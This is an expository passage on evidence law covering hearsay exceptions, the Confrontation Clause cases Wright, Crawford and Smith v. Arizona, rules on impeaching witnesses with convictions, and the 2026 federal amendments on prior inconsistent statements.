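The Federal Rules kept the traditional system, a general ban with a long list of exceptions. The committee acknowledged complaints that this system is bulky and does not realistically separate good hearsay from bad.

### What the exceptions put in its place

Each exception rests on some other reason for trusting the statement. An excited utterance is a statement about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. In theory, a person in that state has no opportunity to make up a story. Their memory of the event is also less likely to have faded. But they may still have misperceived the event, since a frightened person may see badly.

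The exception for business records relies on routine. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The business must also keep such records regularly. A custodian or other qualified witness must show that these conditions are met, although a written certificate is often enough. Routine record-keeping gives some assurance of accuracy as well as honesty, because a business that relies on its own records has reason to get them right. The other side can still keep a record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared is untrustworthy.

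Some hearsay exceptions apply only when the declarant is unavailable, for instance because the declarant has died, refuses to testify or no longer remembers the subject. One covers statements against interest, which are so damaging to the declarant's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. "I took the money" is a typical example. The exception guards against lies better than against mistakes, since people can sincerely admit to a debt but get the amount wrong.

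The exception for dying declarations has an older justification. An English judge said in 1881 that nobody about to meet his Maker would do so "with a lie upon his lips". Even if he was right, this again concerns only honesty, and an honest person dying of a gunshot may never have had a clear view of who fired.

Rule 807 provides a residual exception for statements that fit none of the listed categories. The statement must have "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness" and be more probative on the point than any other evidence the party offering it can obtain through reasonable efforts. That party must also notify the other side so that it has a fair opportunity to respond.

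When one person reports what another said, Rule 805 requires a hearsay exception for each statement. This makes sense because each report adds a chance of error. Suppose a nurse writes in a hospital record that a patient said he had fallen off a ladder. The exception for business records can cover what the nurse wrote, and the one for statements made for medical treatment can cover what the patient said. If the patient added that his brother had blamed the landlord for the ladder, the brother's remark would need its own exception.

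### Attacking a witness who is not there

A hearsay exception allows the factfinder to consider a statement but doesn't require the factfinder to believe it. Rule 806 lets the other side attack the absent declarant's credibility with any evidence it could have used if the declarant had testified. Suppose the guard shouted "It's Ellis!" on seeing the figure, and the judge admits this as an excited utterance. Ellis's lawyer may then introduce evidence that the guard had a grudge against Ellis. The side that offered the statement may respond with evidence supporting the guard's credibility.

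Witnesses who testify normally get a chance to explain or deny an earlier statement that conflicts with their testimony. An absent declarant may never get that chance, so Rule 806 allows the conflicting statement without it, regardless of when the declarant made the statement. If the guard told a friend a week later that the face had been in shadow, Ellis's lawyer can call the friend. If the lawyer finds the guard, he may call the guard too and ask questions as if on cross-examination.

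Rule 806 covers hearsay and a few related kinds of statement, such as those of a party's employees and co-conspirators. It does not, and need not, cover words that a party offers for some purpose other than their truth. In *Street*, for example, attacking the accomplice's honesty would have been pointless because the prosecution wasn't asking the jury to believe him.

### Can other evidence make an absent source trustworthy?

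Most hearsay exceptions concern the circumstances in which someone spoke. A judge could also ask whether other evidence confirms what the person said, and American law has changed on whether such confirmation should count.

In *Idaho v. Wright* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1990), prosecutors had charged Laura Lee Wright and Robert Giles with sexually abusing her two young daughters. The younger girl was three at the time of the trial and could not communicate with the jury. A paediatrician, John Jambura, testified about what she had told him. She had said yes when he asked about one form of abuse by her father, and had then volunteered that he did it more to her sister. Jambura had asked leading questions and had not taped the interview. The trial judge admitted his testimony under Idaho's residual exception, partly because of physical evidence of abuse and because the older girl had identified the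 same people.

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives criminal defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. When it decided this case, the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use an absent witness's words if they fell within a long-established hearsay exception or had "particularized guarantees of trustworthiness". The Court held, by five votes to four, that the girl's statements to Jambura met neither condition. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that these guarantees had to come from the circumstances in which a person made the statement, not from other evidence that corroborated it.

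O'Connor's main argument was based on the purpose of the hearsay exceptions. They apply when the circumstances make it so clear that the speaker is truthful that cross-examination would add little. Corroboration does not show that a statement was made in such circumstances. Her example was a statement made under duress, which may happen to be true. Cross-examination would still be very useful for finding out why the person made it, and corroboration could not replace it. Admitting a suspect statement because other evidence supports it would be "bootstrapping on the trustworthiness of other evidence at trial".

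She also warned about partial corroboration. Medical evidence may confirm that someone abused a child without showing who did it, yet a jury may conclude from it that the child's whole account is reliable. Justice White had a similar doubt in *Spinelli* about the informant who correctly described Apartment 201.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought it common sense that one of the best ways to judge a statement is to check it against other evidence. If a child mentions a scar on the abuser's abdomen and the suspect has one, we are more likely to believe the child. O'Connor's approach could admit a spontaneous statement even if it was full of undisputed factual errors. Kennedy also doubted that a judge could separate the circumstances of a statement from other evidence. O'Connor allowed judges to consider whether a child used words unexpected at that age, but a judge can't know whether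 the words are unexpected without evidence of where the child might have learned them. A defendant can also examine corroborating evidence and challenge it in court, which is harder to do with a judge's impression that a child spoke spontaneously.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. Reasoning is circular if a source's own word is the only reason to trust it. Rule 801(d)(2) guards against this in a different setting. If a man says that he is a company's agent, the court must consider his statement, but the statement alone is not enough to prove it. Corroboration comes from outside the source, so it can be evidence about the source as long as the factfinder doesn't count it twice.

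As with an informant's tip, confirming a detail shows little about its source if an unreliable source could easily have got it right. Suppose the absent guard said that Ellis took the cash box and dropped a blue glove behind a shelf. Everyone in the building knows that the cash box is missing, so the jury learns almost nothing about the guard from confirmation that it is gone. If the police then find the glove, a guard who saw nothing is much less likely to have known about it. But a guard who had robbed the storeroom would also know about the glove, and would have a motive to blame Ellis. Confirmed details are better evidence that a source had access to the facts than that the source is honest about them.

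In *Wright*, the medical evidence was like the missing cash box on the question of who abused the younger girl. The scar in Kennedy's example is more like the glove, although a child who lives with a man may know about his scars for innocent reasons. The older sister's testimony differed from both because she identified the abuser. Its value as corroboration depended on whether either girl's account had influenced the other's, which a judge could have looked into. O'Connor's rule required judges to ignore that testimony when deciding whether the younger girl's statement was trustworthy. O'Connor had good reasons to distrust some corroboration, but they don't justify excluding all of it.

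Wadsworth (1992), in *Constitutional Admissibility of Hearsay under the Confrontation Clause*, concluded that *Wright* gave defendants more protection, perhaps at the expense of some victims, such as sexually abused children.

The Federal Rules have since adopted Kennedy's position. Since 2019, Rule 807 has required judges to consider the circumstances of a statement together with "evidence, if any, corroborating the statement". Rule 804(b)(3) requires corroborating circumstances when a party in a criminal case offers a statement that tends to expose the declarant to criminal liability. Since 2024, it has also required judges to consider "any evidence that supports or undermines" such a statement. The change can help defendants as well as prosecutors, because a defendant may want to prove that someone else confessed to the crime. Some states are following. In February 2025, according to minutes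 in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025), the court's advisory committee voted unanimously for a similar change to the state's rule on statements against interest and set up a group to look at Rule 807.

A drawback of the new approach is that a judge who considers everything that supports or undermines a statement comes close to deciding whether it is true. The original committee had wanted to leave that decision to the jury.

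### *Smith v. Arizona*

*Wright* did not prevent these amendments, because in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) the Supreme Court had abandoned the constitutional test that *Wright* applied. *Crawford* held that the Confrontation Clause requires "that reliability be assessed in a particular manner", by cross-examination rather than by a judge's own assessment. The prosecution may therefore use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement to prove what it asserts only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them, however trustworthy a judge thinks the statement is. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if the person made it mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution, though the justices disagree about the exact test.

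*Crawford* covers only statements offered for their truth, so prosecutors gained a strong incentive to argue that they were offering a statement for some other reason. Arizona did this in *Smith*. In December 2019, officers searched a property in Yuma County and found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state crime laboratory, tested eight items and recorded her work in typed notes and a signed report. She then left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial, the prosecution replaced her with Greggory Longoni, another analyst from the state laboratory, who would give an "independent opinion" on her testing. The prosecution told the court that it expected him to reach the same conclusion as Rast.

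Longoni had taken no part in the tests. He went through Rast's records in front of the jury, describing her methods and confirming that she had followed the laboratory's procedures. When the prosecutor asked whether a "blank" had been run for one item to check that the equipment was clean, Longoni replied, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his opinion on four of the items, and each opinion matched Rast's. The jury convicted Smith.

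Arizona's Court of Appeals upheld the convictions. It reasoned that Rast's statements served only to show the basis of Longoni's opinion, and that Longoni, whom Smith could cross-examine, was the real witness. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* notes that North Carolina had allowed substitute analysts on the same theory. The Supreme Court had left the question unclear in *Williams v. Illinois* (2012). Five justices rejected the theory there, but the defendant still lost because one of the five thought the laboratory report was too informal to be testimonial.

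A clear majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the theory in *Smith*. Kagan wrote that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, they come into evidence for their truth. Longoni could say that an item was marijuana only because he accepted that Rast had run the tests she described and got the results she recorded. If she had lied about that, his opinion would have been worthless. In *Street*, by contrast, the prosecution's point held even if the accomplice had lied.

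Using a statement to judge a witness's credibility is often quite different from using it to prove facts. Arizona's courts had said that the underlying records help a jury decide whether an expert's opinion is credible. Kagan agreed, but observed that the jury can't decide this without deciding whether the records are true.

The ruling still leaves room for substitute experts. Longoni could have explained from his own knowledge how his laboratory normally tests drugs and keeps track of samples. The prosecution could also have asked him hypothetically what the substance was if an analyst had run these tests and got these results, but it would then have had to prove separately that Rast got them. Similarly, a second AI evaluator that scores a program by reading the first evaluator's test notes may catch a bad inference, but it can't tell from the notes whether the tests were actually run.

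Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed with the ruling for Smith but not with the majority's reasoning. He thought Longoni should not have stated as fact that Rast followed procedures he had not seen her follow. But he thought a jury may generally hear what an expert relied on, so long as the judge instructs the jury to use it only to evaluate the expert's opinion. Federal Rule 703 allows this if the value of the information for that purpose substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. He also thought the majority was reviving the discredited practice of requiring experts to answer hypothetical questions. Lawyers loaded these questions with their own version of the facts, and one ran to 83 pages of typed transcript.

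Alito's history is a good argument against making every expert testify through hypotheticals. His distinction holds for some uses of an expert's sources. If Longoni had overlooked a page of Rast's notes, for example, the defence could have used that page to show that he was careless, whether or not the page was correct. But the distinction doesn't hold for the prosecution's use of the notes. A jury can judge whether Longoni reasoned well from the notes without believing them, but it then learns only what would follow if Rast was right. To convict Smith, the jury also had to believe Rast, and his lawyer couldn't question her because she wasn't there.

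In *Smith*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial. It sent that question back to Arizona's Court of Appeals, along with a dispute about whether the state had raised it too late. Kagan suggested that the state court look at why Rast made each record. Notes that a laboratory keeps mainly to satisfy an accreditation body, or that an analyst writes as reminders, may not be testimonial. If they are not, the Confrontation Clause would not keep them out, even when the prosecution offers them for their truth.

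## Impeachment: attacking the witness without proving the facts

Elizabeth Rast did not come to court. When a witness does, the other side can try to impeach them, which means showing that they shouldn't be believed. Successful impeachment makes the testimony count for less, but it doesn't prove anything about the events in dispute. Much of the law of impeachment exists to stop factfinders from treating it as proof of those events.

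### The modes of attack

Suppose the guard testifies that he saw Ellis leave the storeroom, and Ellis's lawyer brings out that the two were rivals for a promotion. This attack for bias mostly concerns the guard's honesty, though a grudge can also lead a sincere witness to mistake someone he only half saw for his enemy. Evidence of bias can help a factfinder more than a general reputation for lying, because it suggests which way the testimony is likely to be wrong.

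The Federal Rules contain no general rule on bias, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Abel* (1984) that they allow parties to prove it. At Abel's trial for bank robbery, his accomplice Kurt Ehle testified against him. A defence witness, Robert Mills, then said that Ehle had talked in prison about framing Abel. The prosecution recalled Ehle, who testified that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members swore to lie for one another. The jury now had a strong reason to doubt Mills, but they had also heard that Abel was in the gang. The trial judge tried to limit the prejudice to Abel by keeping out the gang's name, the Aryan Brotherhood.

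An attack on perception or memory concerns accuracy. Ellis's lawyer might show that the guard had left their glasses at home, or had met Ellis only once. In *Toohey v. Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1965), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, allowed medical evidence that a witness was prone to hysteria. Lord Pearce compared this to letting an eye specialist testify that a witness who claims to have seen something fifty yards away can't see beyond twenty.

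Rule 608 allows an attack on a witness's character, but only on their character for truthfulness. A former employer may testify that the guard is untruthful, in their opinion, or has a reputation for lying, but may not tell the jury about particular lies. The judge may let Ellis's lawyer ask the guard about particular lies, such as a false statement on a job application. If the guard denies it, the lawyer can't call another witness or produce the application to prove the lie as evidence of bad character. Rule 609 makes an exception for convictions, which a party may prove with court records.

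A contradiction can cast doubt on a witness's honesty or accuracy. If the guard says the corridor light was on and an electrician testifies that it had failed that morning, the guard may be lying or misremembering. Either way, the identification is weaker, because the jury now has reason to think the corridor was dark.

### Keeping the attack away from the facts

Courts generally forbid the inference that a person who behaved badly before probably did so again. *Closing Pandora's Box* (2015) describes this ban on propensity evidence and its exceptions for past acts that prove something else, such as a defendant's knowledge or intent. An attack on a witness's character for truthfulness needs a separate exception because, as Miller (2014) explains, it relies on the inference that a witness with a propensity to lie is acting on it in court. The law thus allows character as evidence that a witness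 is lying on the stand but not that a defendant committed the crime, even though both inferences assume that people behave consistently.

Courts also restrict outside evidence on side issues, which lawyers call collateral matters. The leading case is *Attorney General v. Hitchcock* (1847), in which the Crown accused a maltster of using a cistern without giving the revenue authorities the required notice. A Crown witness testified that the maltster had used the cistern. The defence asked the witness whether he had told someone that revenue officers had offered him £20 for his evidence, and he denied it. The defence wanted to call another witness to testify that he had said this, but the Court of Exchequer didn't allow it, because being offered a bribe doesn't discredit a man who doesn't accept it.

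Chief Baron Pollock's test was whether the party could have proved the fact as part of its own case if the witness had never mentioned it. The electrician's evidence passes this test, because the lighting bears on whether anyone could have recognised Ellis. If the guard had also mentioned eating soup in the canteen before the shift, a cook's evidence that there was no soup that day would fail the test, although it might show that the guard's memory is poor. Proof of bias is an exception, so the defence could have contradicted the witness if he had denied taking the money.

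The reason for the restriction is practical. Baron Rolfe thought that courts might look into every such question "if we lived for a thousand years instead of about sixty or seventy". Judges can apply much the same reasoning under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules. But the distinction between a witness's credibility and the facts in dispute can nearly disappear, as England's Court of Appeal recognised in *R v. Funderburk* (1990), a sexual offence case. When two people disagree about what they did in private, a fact that damages one person's credibility may decide the case.

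A party can also misuse impeachment to get around the hearsay rule. In *United States v. Morlang* (1975), a bribery case, the prosecution called Fred Wilmoth, a former co-defendant who had pleaded guilty, knowing that his testimony would help Morlang. When Wilmoth denied having said that Morlang was involved, the prosecution called a fellow prisoner to contradict him. The prisoner testified that Wilmoth had said one of them had to take the blame so that the other could stay out and look after the business.

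In theory, the prisoner's account showed only that the jury shouldn't believe Wilmoth. But the prosecution had no reason to call Wilmoth just to discredit him. It wanted the jury to hear that he had implicated Morlang. The federal Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit overturned the conviction, holding that a party may not use impeachment as "a mere subterfuge" to put inadmissible evidence before the jury.

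A test based on a lawyer's purpose is hard to apply, since lawyers rarely admit to a pretext. The same court moved away from it in *United States v. Ince* (1994), where a witness said she couldn't remember the defendant's alleged confession to her. The judges asked instead how much her testimony had hurt the prosecution. Her testimony had done hardly any harm, so there was almost nothing to impeach, and there was a great danger that the jury would use her earlier statement as proof of the confession. This test is better because a judge can apply it by comparing the testimony with the statement. Lawyers in federal courts now have little reason to use the pretext, because the amended Rule 801 lets juries treat a testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statements as proof.

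### Limits on supporting a witness

A party may not offer evidence of a witness's truthful character until the other side has attacked it. Otherwise every trial could begin with friends and employers vouching for the witnesses. The drafting committee treated evidence of misconduct as an attack on character, but not evidence of bias. If Ellis's lawyer shows only that the guard wanted the same promotion, the prosecution may try to show that there was no rivalry, but it may not call the guard's old headmaster to testify that the guard is honest. Whether contradicting a witness's testimony counts as an attack on character depends on the circumstances. Rule 610 bars both sides from using a witness's religious beliefs to support or attack credibility.

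Lawyers may argue from the evidence that a witness is truthful, for example by pointing out that she had nothing to gain, but they may not vouch for her by giving their personal assurance that she is telling the truth. In *United States v. Young* (1985), the Supreme Court identified two dangers of vouching by prosecutors. Jurors may suppose that the prosecutor, who can't be cross-examined, knows of evidence they haven't heard, or they may trust the government's judgment instead of their own.

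Experts may not vouch for a witness either. In *United States v. Azure* (1986), a paediatrician testified that a girl who had reported sexual abuse was believable and that he saw no reason to doubt she was telling the truth. The federal Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit overturned the conviction because he had put "a stamp of believability" on her whole story. Many courts do let an expert explain, for instance, how stress affects an eyewitness's memory. Jurors can use that information to judge the witness for themselves, whereas the paediatrician gave them his conclusion.

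### Convictions: the hard case

Under the common law, people convicted of serious crimes could not testify. They can testify now, but the other side may use the conviction to attack their honesty. The usual reasoning, which Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* calls dubious, is that anyone who breaks the law has in a sense lied to society. This makes some sense for perjury or fraud, but much less for a bar fight.

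Under Rule 609, a judge must admit a recent conviction against any witness, without weighing it against prejudice, if proving the crime required proving a dishonest act or false statement. For other crimes, a recent conviction can be admitted under the rule only if the crime was punishable by death or more than a year in prison (Justia, *Rule 609. Impeachment by Evidence of a Criminal Conviction*). If the witness is the defendant in a criminal case, the conviction's probative value must also outweigh its prejudicial effect. For any other witness, Rule 403 applies, and the judge admits the conviction unless the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. If more than ten years have passed since the conviction or the witness's release, whichever is later, the probative value of any conviction of any witness must substantially outweigh its prejudicial effect.

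Suppose Ellis is on trial for burgling the storeroom and wants to testify that he was at home. He was convicted of another burglary four years ago. The prosecution may offer that conviction to show that he would lie under oath, but jurors may conclude that because he committed one burglary, he probably committed this one too. The judge can tell them not to, but experiments give reason to doubt that jurors follow that instruction.

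The likelihood ratio shows how little the permitted inference can contribute. A guilty defendant who testifies nearly always denies the crime, because he has so much to lose. Suppose an innocent defendant always denies it, a guilty one with a clean record denies it 98% of the time, and a guilty one with a conviction denies it 99% of the time. A denial then favours innocence by a ratio of about 1.02 with a clean record and 1.01 with a conviction. The denial is very weak evidence in both cases, and the conviction hardly changes its value. But if jurors take the conviction to mean that Ellis is the sort of man who burgles storerooms, it might triple the odds of guilt in their minds.

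Most defendants do more than deny the charge. If Ellis says that he lent his key to a colleague that night, a record of fraud might help the jury decide whether he made this up. But a guilty man facing prison has a motive to invent such a story even if he has never lied in court before, and the jury can see that motive without hearing about his past.

Bellin (2024) concludes that the rule's logic fails when the witness is the defendant, and would abolish Rule 609 altogether. He would also ban questions about a defendant's past conduct that have nothing to do with his testimony. The best counterargument is that a defendant who testifies asks the jury to trust him. New Hampshire's Supreme Court wrote in *State v. Duke* (1956) that jurors should know "what sort of person is asking them to take his word". This is a reasonable argument for admitting a perjury conviction but a weak one for admitting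 a burglary conviction in a burglary trial, because "what sort of person" the defendant is comes very close to what jurors must ignore under the ban on propensity evidence.

Some states already give defendants more protection. Michigan's *Rule 609 Impeachment by Evidence of a Criminal Conviction* covers only crimes with an element of dishonesty, false statement or theft, so a party can't use an ordinary assault conviction to attack any witness's truthfulness. Montana does not allow impeachment with convictions at all. Kansas and Hawaii bar it against defendants who have not first offered evidence of their own credibility.

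The rule can affect a trial even if the jury never hears about the conviction. In 1985, prosecutors in New Orleans charged John Thompson with murder and with an unrelated armed robbery, and tried the robbery first. After the jury convicted him, he decided not to testify at the murder trial, where prosecutors could have used the robbery conviction to impeach him. He received a death sentence. In 1999, an investigator found a laboratory report that prosecutors had never disclosed, showing that the robber's blood type differed from Thompson's. A Louisiana appeals court overturned the murder conviction because the wrongful robbery conviction had kept him from testifying, and a second jury acquitted him in 2003.

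A defendant who stays silent for this reason normally has no remedy on appeal. The Supreme Court held in *Luce v. United States* (1984) that defendants can challenge a ruling admitting a conviction only if they testify. In *Ohler v. United States* (2000), it held that a defendant who mentions the conviction first, to soften its effect, also gives up the challenge. Appeals courts therefore cannot correct many of these rulings.

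### The proposed amendment

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the Federal Rules, proposed a stricter test for impeaching defendants with convictions not based on falsity. A conviction's probative value would have to *substantially* outweigh its prejudicial effect. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had misapplied the present test, admitting convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. *Luce* made the problem worse by keeping most of those rulings from appeals courts. The committee had already rejected proposals to abolish the rule or to ban impeachment with any conviction not based on falsity.

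The proposal also ends the ten-year period at the start of the trial, because courts had been using different dates. Only one of the fifteen public comments was critical, and it was about that date. The American Association for Justice (2026), a trial lawyers' group, wanted the official note to describe the new test as "protective of defendants", so that judges would not read it as only a procedural change.

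On 7 May 2026, the advisory committee voted 7–2 to recommend final approval, with the Department of Justice in favour. The supervising Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) agreed unanimously and asked the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, to send the amendment to the Supreme Court. According to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the Conference's senior executive arm then intervened and the Department of Justice abruptly withdrew its support. The old test was still in force in early December 2026. Even without this setback, the amendment could not have taken effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court and Congress must have time to consider it.

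Adding "substantially" might make a real difference. Rule 609 already uses "substantially outweighs" for convictions more than ten years old, and the Senate committee that reviewed that provision expected judges to admit them very rarely. But the rule on old convictions also requires the judge to rely on specific facts, which the new test for defendants would not. A judge who thinks a previous burglary is strong evidence about a defendant's honesty could still admit the conviction. The amendment would also leave *Luce* in place, so appeal courts would seldom see the mistake.

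### False in one thing, false in everything

Under the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, a single proved falsehood is a reason to reject everything a witness says. Justice Joseph Story gave it a strong form in *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), writing that courts were bound to apply it if a party misstated a fact about which he could hardly be mistaken.

A factfinder who learns that one of a witness's assertions was false should be much more careful with the others, but each of those may still be more likely true than false. Suppose 80% of witnesses are careful and get 5% of their assertions wrong, while the other 20% are unreliable and get half of theirs wrong. Before the factfinder knows anything about a particular witness, the chance that any one assertion is false is 14%. After the factfinder learns that one assertion was false, the chance that the witness is unreliable rises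 from 20% to 71%, and the chance that another assertion is false rises from 14% to 37%.

The calculation assumes that falsehoods occur at random, but people usually lie for a reason. A man who lies about where he spent the night to hide an affair may have no reason to lie about the car he saw outside. Similarly, an AI evaluator that finds an invented reference in a research summary should check all the other references, but it has little reason to reject a calculation in the same summary that it can redo.

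John Henry Wigmore, the leading American evidence scholar of the early twentieth century, called the maxim, in its stronger forms, "absolutely false as a maxim of life". He thought the weaker form was unnecessary because jurors already know they may disbelieve a liar. Many American courts have rejected the maxim as a binding rule for similar reasons. It also conflicts with the principle, which Gorsuch repeated in *Garland v. Ming Dai*, that a factfinder may accept part of a witness's testimony and reject the rest. Some judges still instruct juries that they may, but need not, apply the maxim, usually only when a witness deliberately lied about something important. In the asylum case *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007), the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let an immigration judge infer from one false document that other evidence was false too, but it made exceptions, such as for lies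 told to escape persecution.

A defendant's lie can also become evidence about the crime. When jurors reject a defendant's denial, the prosecution normally has no more proof than before. But in *Wright v. West* (1992), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the lead opinion that jurors may treat testimony they find perjured as affirmative evidence of guilt. England's Court of Appeal set stricter conditions in *R v. Lucas* (1981) for using a defendant's lie to corroborate an accomplice. The lie must be deliberate and concern a material issue, and independent evidence or an admission must show that it is a lie. The defendant must also have told it because he knew he was guilty and feared the truth. The court wanted judges to remind jurors, where appropriate, that people sometimes lie out of shame or to strengthen a true defence.

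## Prior inconsistent statements: credibility use and proof of the facts

A lawyer can also impeach a witness by showing that she once told a different story. Unlike a grudge or a conviction, the earlier story concerns the events in dispute, so jurors might treat it as proof of what happened. Under the common law, they were not allowed to use it that way, and American federal courts followed this rule for most such statements until 1 December 2026.

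### A red car or a blue one

Suppose a car hits a cyclist and drives off. The cyclist sues Hale, who owns a red car, and only one bystander noticed the colour. She told a police officer that evening that the car was red. At trial, she testifies that it was blue.

Under the older rule, the cyclist's lawyer may confront the witness with her statement to the officer, and the jury may conclude from the contradiction that her testimony deserves little belief, which is credibility use. The jury may not conclude from the statement that the car was red, because that would be substantive use, and for that purpose the statement is hearsay. If the jurors reject her testimony completely, they have no evidence of the car's colour, and the cyclist, who has the burden of proof, loses.

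A judge can end a trial before the case reaches the jury if the party with the burden of proof has too little evidence for a reasonable jury to find in its favour. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), explained in a memo that judges count only substantive evidence when they decide whether to do so.

The first statement would help the cyclist more if a second bystander testified that the car was red, because it would weaken the only testimony on the other side. If Hale's car were blue, it would matter little to him which use the judge allowed, because he wouldn't have to prove that the car was red, only keep the jury from believing that it was blue.

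We can calculate how much information the older rule discards. Suppose the car was either red or blue, and nothing else favours either colour. The bystander had a 90% chance of naming the right colour that evening but only a 70% chance at the trial two years later, and her mistakes on the two occasions are independent. If the car was red, the chance that she says "red" and then "blue" is 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3). If it was blue, the chance is 0.07 (0.1 × 0.7). Together the statements favour red by a ratio of about 3.9, which makes the chance that the car was red 79%. Under the older rule, which allows only credibility use, her earlier statement can at most make her trial testimony worthless, which leaves the chance at 50%.

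The two uses lead to different conclusions about the colour only if the first statement is more reliable than the second. If each statement had a 70% chance of being right, they would cancel out, and the jury's estimate would be 50% whichever use the judge allowed.

The two uses are also hard to separate in a juror's mind. The bystander contradicted herself, so a juror can see that at least one of her statements was wrong without deciding which. But how much her earlier statement that the car was red undermines her testimony that it was blue usually depends on how likely it is that the car was red. Capra pointed out that the impeachment value of earlier statements in general often depends on their being true.

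### The case for the older rule, and the replies

When the bystander spoke to the officer, she was not under oath, nobody cross-examined her, and the jury could not watch her. In *State v. Saporen* (1939), Minnesota's Supreme Court explained why questioning a witness later might not make up for this. The court wrote that the virtue of cross-examination is that "its strokes fall while the iron is hot", since a false story hardens if nobody challenges it for months.

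The committee that drafted the Federal Rules found this unconvincing because the witness is now in court and under oath, and the jury can watch her deny or try to explain the earlier statement. The drafters also thought the earlier statement more likely to be true than the testimony, because the witness made it closer to the event and before the lawsuit could influence her. The drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 801* explains that if she confirms the earlier statement in court, she has adopted it as her testimony, so there is no problem.

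The drafters' reply works well if the bystander admits that she said "red". Hale's lawyer can then ask her about the street lighting and whether the officer suggested the colour. It works less well if she denies having said it or claims not to remember the conversation. Defenders of the reply cite *Nelson v. O'Neil* (1971), in which the Supreme Court observed that a witness's denial had helped the defendant more than any cross-examination could have. Hale's lawyer already has the testimony he wants, but he still needs to discredit "red", and a witness who insists that she never said it can't tell him why she did. He can cross-examine the officer about what she said, but the officer doesn't know what she saw.

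Another reply is that jurors can't follow the instruction to use a statement for one purpose and not the other. The present committee's members mostly based this claim on courtroom experience, though researchers have also tested limiting instructions in experiments.

### Fifty years of amendments

The drafters proposed to admit every inconsistent statement of a testifying witness as proof of the facts. Graham, in *Employing Inconsistent Statements for Impeachment and as Substantive Evidence*, called this a significant departure from the common law. Congress narrowed the proposal. Under Rule 801(d)(1)(A), which took effect in 1975, an inconsistent statement could prove the facts only if the witness made it under penalty of perjury, either in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) or in a formal proceeding such as an earlier trial. The bystander's remark to the officer therefore did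 not qualify. The House Judiciary Committee reasoned that nobody could dispute that a witness had made a statement in a deposition or formal proceeding, and that the oath and the formality made the statement more reliable.

In practice the narrow rule mostly helped prosecutors, who can question a witness under oath before a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring charges. One federal prosecutor told a committee symposium in 2016 that he took "wobblers", witnesses who accuse the defendant one week and not the next, before the grand jury in a week when they were accusing the defendant. Defendants have no similar way to preserve a witness's story.

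The law treated a witness's earlier *consistent* statements more generously. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) had always allowed them as proof if they rebutted a charge that the witness had recently made up the story or acquired a motive to lie. A 2014 amendment extended this to consistent statements that restore a witness's credibility after other kinds of attack, such as a claim of faulty memory.

The result was that consistent and inconsistent statements were treated unequally. Suppose the bystander also told her sister that evening that the car was blue, and the judge lets Hale's lawyer use this to answer the attack on her memory. The jury could treat what she told her sister as proof that the car was blue, but could not treat what she told the officer as proof that it was red. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers complained that this favoured the prosecution, because most witnesses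 in criminal trials testify for the prosecution. The defence therefore usually offers the inconsistent statements and the prosecution the consistent ones. The association also expected some jurors to infer from the instructions that the judge thought the consistent statements more reliable.

The amendment in force since 1 December 2026 removes the requirements that the earlier statement be made under oath and in a formal proceeding. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent it to Congress on 8 April with an order applying it to new cases, and to pending ones where that is just and practicable. The jury can now treat any inconsistent statement as evidence of what it asserts if the witness testifies and the other side can cross-examine her about it, so in the example the jury may find that the car was red.

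A judge may still exclude the statement under Rule 403, for instance if proving that the witness made it would take more time than the statement is worth. Rule 613 also still applies. According to a summary by the American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, the witness must normally get a chance to explain or deny the statement before a party proves it with other evidence. The cyclist's lawyer therefore has to ask the bystander about her conversation with the officer before calling the officer.

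### The committee's reasons and its critics

Furman gave the main reasons for the change in a report to the supervising committee. Cross-examination at trial deals with the dangers of hearsay, judges no longer have to give a confusing instruction, and consistent and inconsistent statements now receive the same treatment. The amendment also removes the incentive to call a witness only to impeach him, as prosecutors did in *Morlang*. State practice also supported the change. Capra counted 22 states with broader rules than the federal one, whereas only three depart from the federal rule on excited utterances.

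The proposal drew more disagreement within the committee than from the public. When the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) voted 6–2 to publish it for comment, the Department of Justice abstained. Its prosecutors thought unsworn statements were too unreliable for jurors to believe over testimony. One of the opponents said that jurors can and do follow instructions. The committee received only eight public comments, two of which opposed the change. On 2 May 2025 it recommended final approval by 8 votes to 1. The Department voted in favour, though its representative called the question close. The dissenter predicted that defence lawyers would regret supporting the amendment.

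That prediction is plausible because substantive use matters most to the party with the burden of proof. At the 2024 meeting, a member described a woman who tells police that her husband hit her but testifies that she fell. He said prosecutors did not take such cases to trial under the old rule because they lacked admissible evidence of the assault. A California prosecutor had told the committee earlier that gang prosecutions in that state depend on the statements of witnesses who later recant out of fear.

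Judge Patrick Schiltz, then the committee's chair, argued that jurors already used these statements as proof and that the old rule's distinction was a pretense. He may have been right about jurors, but judges did apply it when deciding whether a case had enough evidence to go to a jury, so the amendment will allow some prosecutions that would previously have failed.

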